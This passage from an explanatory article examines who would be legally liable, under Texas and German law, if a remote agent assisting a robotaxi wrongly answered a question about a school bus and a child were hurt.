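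Koopman's argument is stronger as a claim about responsibility. A passenger who tells a taxi driver that a bus isn't loading is not driving, because the driver can look at the bus and decide. The Austin car sent the question to an agent because it had not determined the answer itself, and it drove on after the agent replied. Whether or not this legally counts as driving, the agent's mistake could have injured a child, and the company knew that agents answered such questions.

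### Who would answer for a wrong reply?

Nobody was injured in Austin, so no court had a reason to award compensation for an agent's answer. Suppose instead that an agent wrongly answers "No" and the car hits a child getting onto the bus.

In Texas, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, so the company would get the ticket for passing the bus, even if an agent made the mistake. The child's family would have to prove much more to win compensation.

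The family could argue that the agent was negligent, meaning that the agent failed to take reasonable care and this caused the injury. An employer normally has to pay for harm caused by an employee's negligence at work, so the family would sue the agent's employer, who is more likely to have the money. They could also argue that the company itself was negligent, for example because it trained agents badly or rewarded them for speed.

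A family would find it harder to recover damages for a contractor's mistake, because a company is not usually liable for an independent contractor's negligence unless it controlled the work. Waymo certifies its vendors' agents, provides their tools and helps check their answers, so the family would have a good argument that Waymo controls the work. If the contractor were in the Philippines, the family would also have the trouble and expense of gathering evidence, and perhaps collecting damages, abroad.

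Whether the agent works for a contractor or for the robotaxi company could make a large difference to what a victim's family receives. Suppose a jury sets damages at $10 million and finds a contractor's agent 60% responsible and the robotaxi company 40%. Texas generally makes a defendant pay only its own share unless that share is more than half. If the court does not hold the robotaxi company responsible for its contractor, the company pays $4 million. If the contractor has only $1 million, the family gets $5 million, half the award. If the agent had been the robotaxi company's own employee, the company would have had to pay the full $10 million.

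The family could also sue the developer of the driving system over a defective design. In Texas, they would have to show that a safer and practical design existed. A strong candidate would be a system that asks the agent about the bus and its signals in separate questions. The developer could reply that the agent would have given the same wrong answer to a clearer question. Only a recording of the agent's screen could help settle that dispute.

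German law would make the family's claim much simpler. The keeper of a vehicle has to pay for injuries caused by the vehicle's operation even if nobody was at fault, except in events such as natural disasters. The family could claim directly from the keeper's insurer without proving whether the agent, the software or the camera was to blame. For automated driving, this liability is limited to €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one event. To recover more, the family would have to prove fault or a defective product.

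| Who might have to pay | Texas | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or technical supervisor | If negligent, though the employer is the likelier target | If at fault, but the keeper's compulsory insurance must cover the supervisor |
| Contractor that employs the agent | Usually, if the agent was negligent | Possibly, unless it chose and supervised the agent carefully |
| Company that runs the fleet | For its own negligence, its employees' and sometimes its contractors' | Yes, as keeper, without proof of fault |
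| Developer or manufacturer | If a design defect caused the injury | If a defective product caused the injury |

German law postpones the argument about blame and leaves it to companies and insurers that can afford experts. However, a keeper who pays through insurance may have less reason to find out why the agent was wrong, so regulators would have to press keepers to investigate. A European Union directive that expressly treats software as a product should make claims against software developers easier, but it covers only products that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

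Criminal law is less settled. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. A remote agent who looks at a poor picture for five seconds and makes an honest mistake is much less blameworthy than that operator, but prosecutors may still find it easier to charge one person than to prove that a company designed the job badly.

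Courts may also have to decide whether an agent owes a duty to people outside the car, and whether an agent can reasonably rely on the car to reject a bad answer. On the second question, the companies' public assurances could work against them, because an agent accused of carelessness could point out that the employer had told a senator the car would ignore unsafe advice.

Either way, much would depend on what the company had recorded. California requires commercial driverless cars to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. That recording would miss an answer the agent gave 40 seconds before the impact, and it would not show the agent's screen in any case. Requiring companies to save what the agent saw, the question, the answer and the time of each would cost little and would protect careful agents as well as injured people.
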